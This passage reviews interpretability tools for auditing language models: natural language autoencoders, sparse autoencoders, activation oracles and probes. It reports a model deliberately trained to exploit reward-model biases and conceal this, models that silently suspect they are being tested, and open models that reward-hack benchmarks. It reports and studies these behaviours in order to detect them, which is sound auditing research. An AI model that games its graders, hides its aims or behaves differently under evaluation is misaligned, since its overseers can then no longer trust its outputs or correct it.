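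They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Some edits had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and others by no more than 15. Opus could read the conversation and, in some runs, use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions of Opus or of models from OpenAI and Google.

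The tools' outputs usually included both the cue and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that the cue caused the behaviour. The NLA's output explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In the randomNum case, an auditor would learn little from a list of concepts that included "parameter names" and "range of values" beyond what the code already showed.

In the experiment, Opus was not allowed to steer the model or ablate anything, because that would have been too close to trying out the edit. The result is therefore evidence against finding causes by reading activations, but not against decomposing a model and then experimenting on the parts.

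Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason why reading activations helps so little in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably improve its predictions. When a model explained its decisions falsely or not at all, methods based on gradients, which estimate how much each fact affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points.

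Most of the other tools mainly reflected what the facts were, and not which ones the model used.

### Turning activations into text

NLAs are meant to spare auditors the work of interpreting thousands of labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the reconstruction loss

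L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, and earns more reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on example summaries. To make these, Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and wrote what a model might be "thinking" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce the summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from summaries. In later training, penalizing the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behaviour helps keep its English readable.

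The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always giving the average, and 1 means it is perfect. If always giving the average would produce an error of 0.5, an NLA with a score of 0.7 has an error of 0.15. The warm start usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

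An NLA describes a whole activation at once instead of splitting the model into parts. If an NLA finds a fault that SAEs miss, that is a point in favour of looking inside models, but not of decomposing them.

### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that received a Russian answer mentioned vodka. The word was probably not the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before it, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the answer began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

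The model seemed fixated on what the user's native language "really" was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This fault was real and nobody had planted it, so the case is better evidence than most. But it doesn't show that other methods would have missed the cause. Karvonen and colleagues described this and three other behaviours from the NLA study without giving the causes, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from the description alone. Someone who notices Russian answers to English prompts might well think to search the training data for more of them. The NLA may still have saved time by making one guess look more promising than the rest.

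A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is a better example of something other methods could miss, because the output may give no sign of it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLA descriptions showed this suspicion 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.

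Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these rates generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the rates would change in the same way if the model only represented how artificial a prompt looks and had no belief about being tested.

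### Auditing a model that exploits its graders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Some of its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of the odd behaviour.

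Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the NLA, they succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and read that this was a known bias of reward models. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as the chocolate bias, but not for the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained both the NLA and the SAE on general data that did not include the invented documents.

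This is the clearest case of a tool that reads activations finding something that conversation and SAEs nearly always missed, but at least 85% of the runs with an NLA failed. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is about 75%, compared with at most 26% for agents without an NLA. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

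The result also depended on the choice of layer, which a real auditor might get wrong. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. The grading may also have helped. The researchers had changed an earlier scoring rule because it gave too little credit to reports that found the motive using evidence from inside the model, but the change favours tools that supply such evidence.

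Searching the training data was sometimes better than any internal tool. When the agent could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, it often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA gave no benefit in that setting. Developers can search their own data, but outside auditors often can't, and a real fault may not come from any particular document.

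### Invented details and false descriptions

NLAs often produce false statements about a text. For a prompt that contained only the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, one NLA produced a quotation about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

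The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them and found that the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of their claims. Yet a language model that saw only a description picked the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96.6% of the time. So a description can contain much useful information even if most of its claims are false or unsupported.

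Training does not reliably correct this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. This can happen because false descriptions can still allow accurate reconstruction. For example, if a model had only two activations, one for texts about dogs and one for recipes, a verbalizer could write "trains" for the first and "chess" for the second, and the reconstructor could still rebuild both perfectly.

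In one experiment, researchers came close to this with a real model. They gave an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, a warm start on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA with a normal start. But 99.3% of its statements about the text were implausible, not much worse than the normal NLA's 92.4%.

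Even the deliberately false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly and were often loosely about the same subject. This may have been enough to rebuild most of the activation. In a related experiment, the researchers ended every starting description with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, and the NLA stopped including the sentence in fewer than 100 training steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it couldn't help the reconstructor, whereas a false sentence that varies with the activation can.

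Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, the capital of Texas. They also point out that independent checks are least available where auditors need them most. The researchers could confirm the cause of the Russian answers in the training data, but an auditor looking for a secret aim in a released model may have nothing to check.

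Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made NLAs' claims about the text substantially more accurate by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training. They also found that Qwen3 8B could identify the native language of an essay's author better from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself, so its activations seemed to contain information that it could not report.

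An auditor may not need an NLA for this, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) likewise found tasks on which descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could learn by reading the input. But these tasks concern the text, and a model that reads well would lose its advantage if the audited model's secret aim left no trace in what the auditor can read.

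Activation oracles let an auditor ask about a particular worry, but the question may suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle may just guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording moved the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that the activation contains, so a negative answer does not show that the concept is absent.

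### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If auditors already know what they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. The auditors collect activations from examples with and without the property, label them, and adjust w and b until the probe separates the two groups. After that, each check takes little more computation than one weighted sum. By contrast, an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens.

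Simple probes were among the tools that beat SAEs on known concepts in Google DeepMind's 2025 work. Probes have an advantage because they learn from examples of what researchers want to detect. Suppose the letting agency's auditors want to know when its network recognises the district with the closed employer. A probe can use every part of the activation that helps. An SAE learns its features without being trained to detect the district, so it may spread the district over several features or leave part of it in the reconstruction error.

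Defenders reply that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, and some evidence supports this. Wu and Che found law-and-order features in Qwen 2.5 that nobody was looking for, and OpenAI's team found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that nobody had named before. But SAEs helped little in AuditBench, where agents had to discover unknown behaviours.

Probes can still help find faults that people know about but struggle to spot. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, or cheating to earn a high score. The researchers found a direction for it by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They report that the probes work on cases well beyond their training data and catch cheating that a language model reading the written reasoning misses. If so, the probes find a fault that another method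 misses, and they do it without decomposing the model.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also reports that three leading open models hacked their rewards in 50% to 96% of attempts at common benchmarks, but its examples of hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do either and still solve the problem honestly. To check what the direction means, the researchers looked at the web texts that activate it most strongly, including one about a machine that cheated at drawing maps. As with SAE labels, this check can miss what the direction responds to more weakly.

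### What a fair comparison would need

Each tool should get the same budget and a similar amount of development. In AuditBench, text completion was no better than chat at first, but became the best tool after the researchers added a helper model to write the inputs. If they had compared a polished internal tool only with plain chat, the internal tool could easily have looked better than it was. Too little development could also make an internal tool look worse than it is, and an SAE that let the agent choose its own inputs might have done better.

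A comparison should also control for what a model reveals when asked directly. When Zhong and colleagues trained models to explain their decisions truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that, among models with planted biases, audits without internal tools succeeded more often on those that openly used the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Internal tools have more to offer when a model's output omits the fault or is misleading about it, so the test should include enough such models.

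Zhong and colleagues also show that the best possible gain from an internal tool has a limit:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the auditor can learn from the earlier answers, the model's explanation and the new input itself. If the tool only repeats what these already show, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the auditor's accuracy. A gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy requires I to be at least 0.005 nats (the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats).

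The test should include models with no fault, and auditors should lose points for false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent lost no points for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. Suppose a company audits 1,000 models, of which 50 have a serious fault, and its auditor finds 58% of the faults with ten guesses per model. The company would have a correct guess for 29 models among 10,000 guesses, 9,500 of which would be about models with no serious fault.

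Average success can also hide what a tool adds. Petri's summaries lowered the agent's overall success in AuditBench from 35.5% to 30.9%. But with them, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. An auditor might therefore want to use both Petri and chat. To find out whether decomposition adds anything, researchers should count the faults that auditors find with it but miss with every other method on the same total budget.

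The hardest requirement to meet is a supply of faults that nobody planted but whose causes are known. Developers could provide some from their own records. For example, Anthropic could give auditors the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered in Russian, without telling them the cause. The auditors would have to be people or models unfamiliar with the case. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it was unfamiliar with the paper that had introduced their misaligned test model.

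One group of auditors could use only conversations and edited prompts. Other groups could also use SAEs, parameter decomposition, NLAs or probes, and test their suspicions by steering and ablation. Each group would submit a ranked list of suspected causes before the developers revealed the answer.
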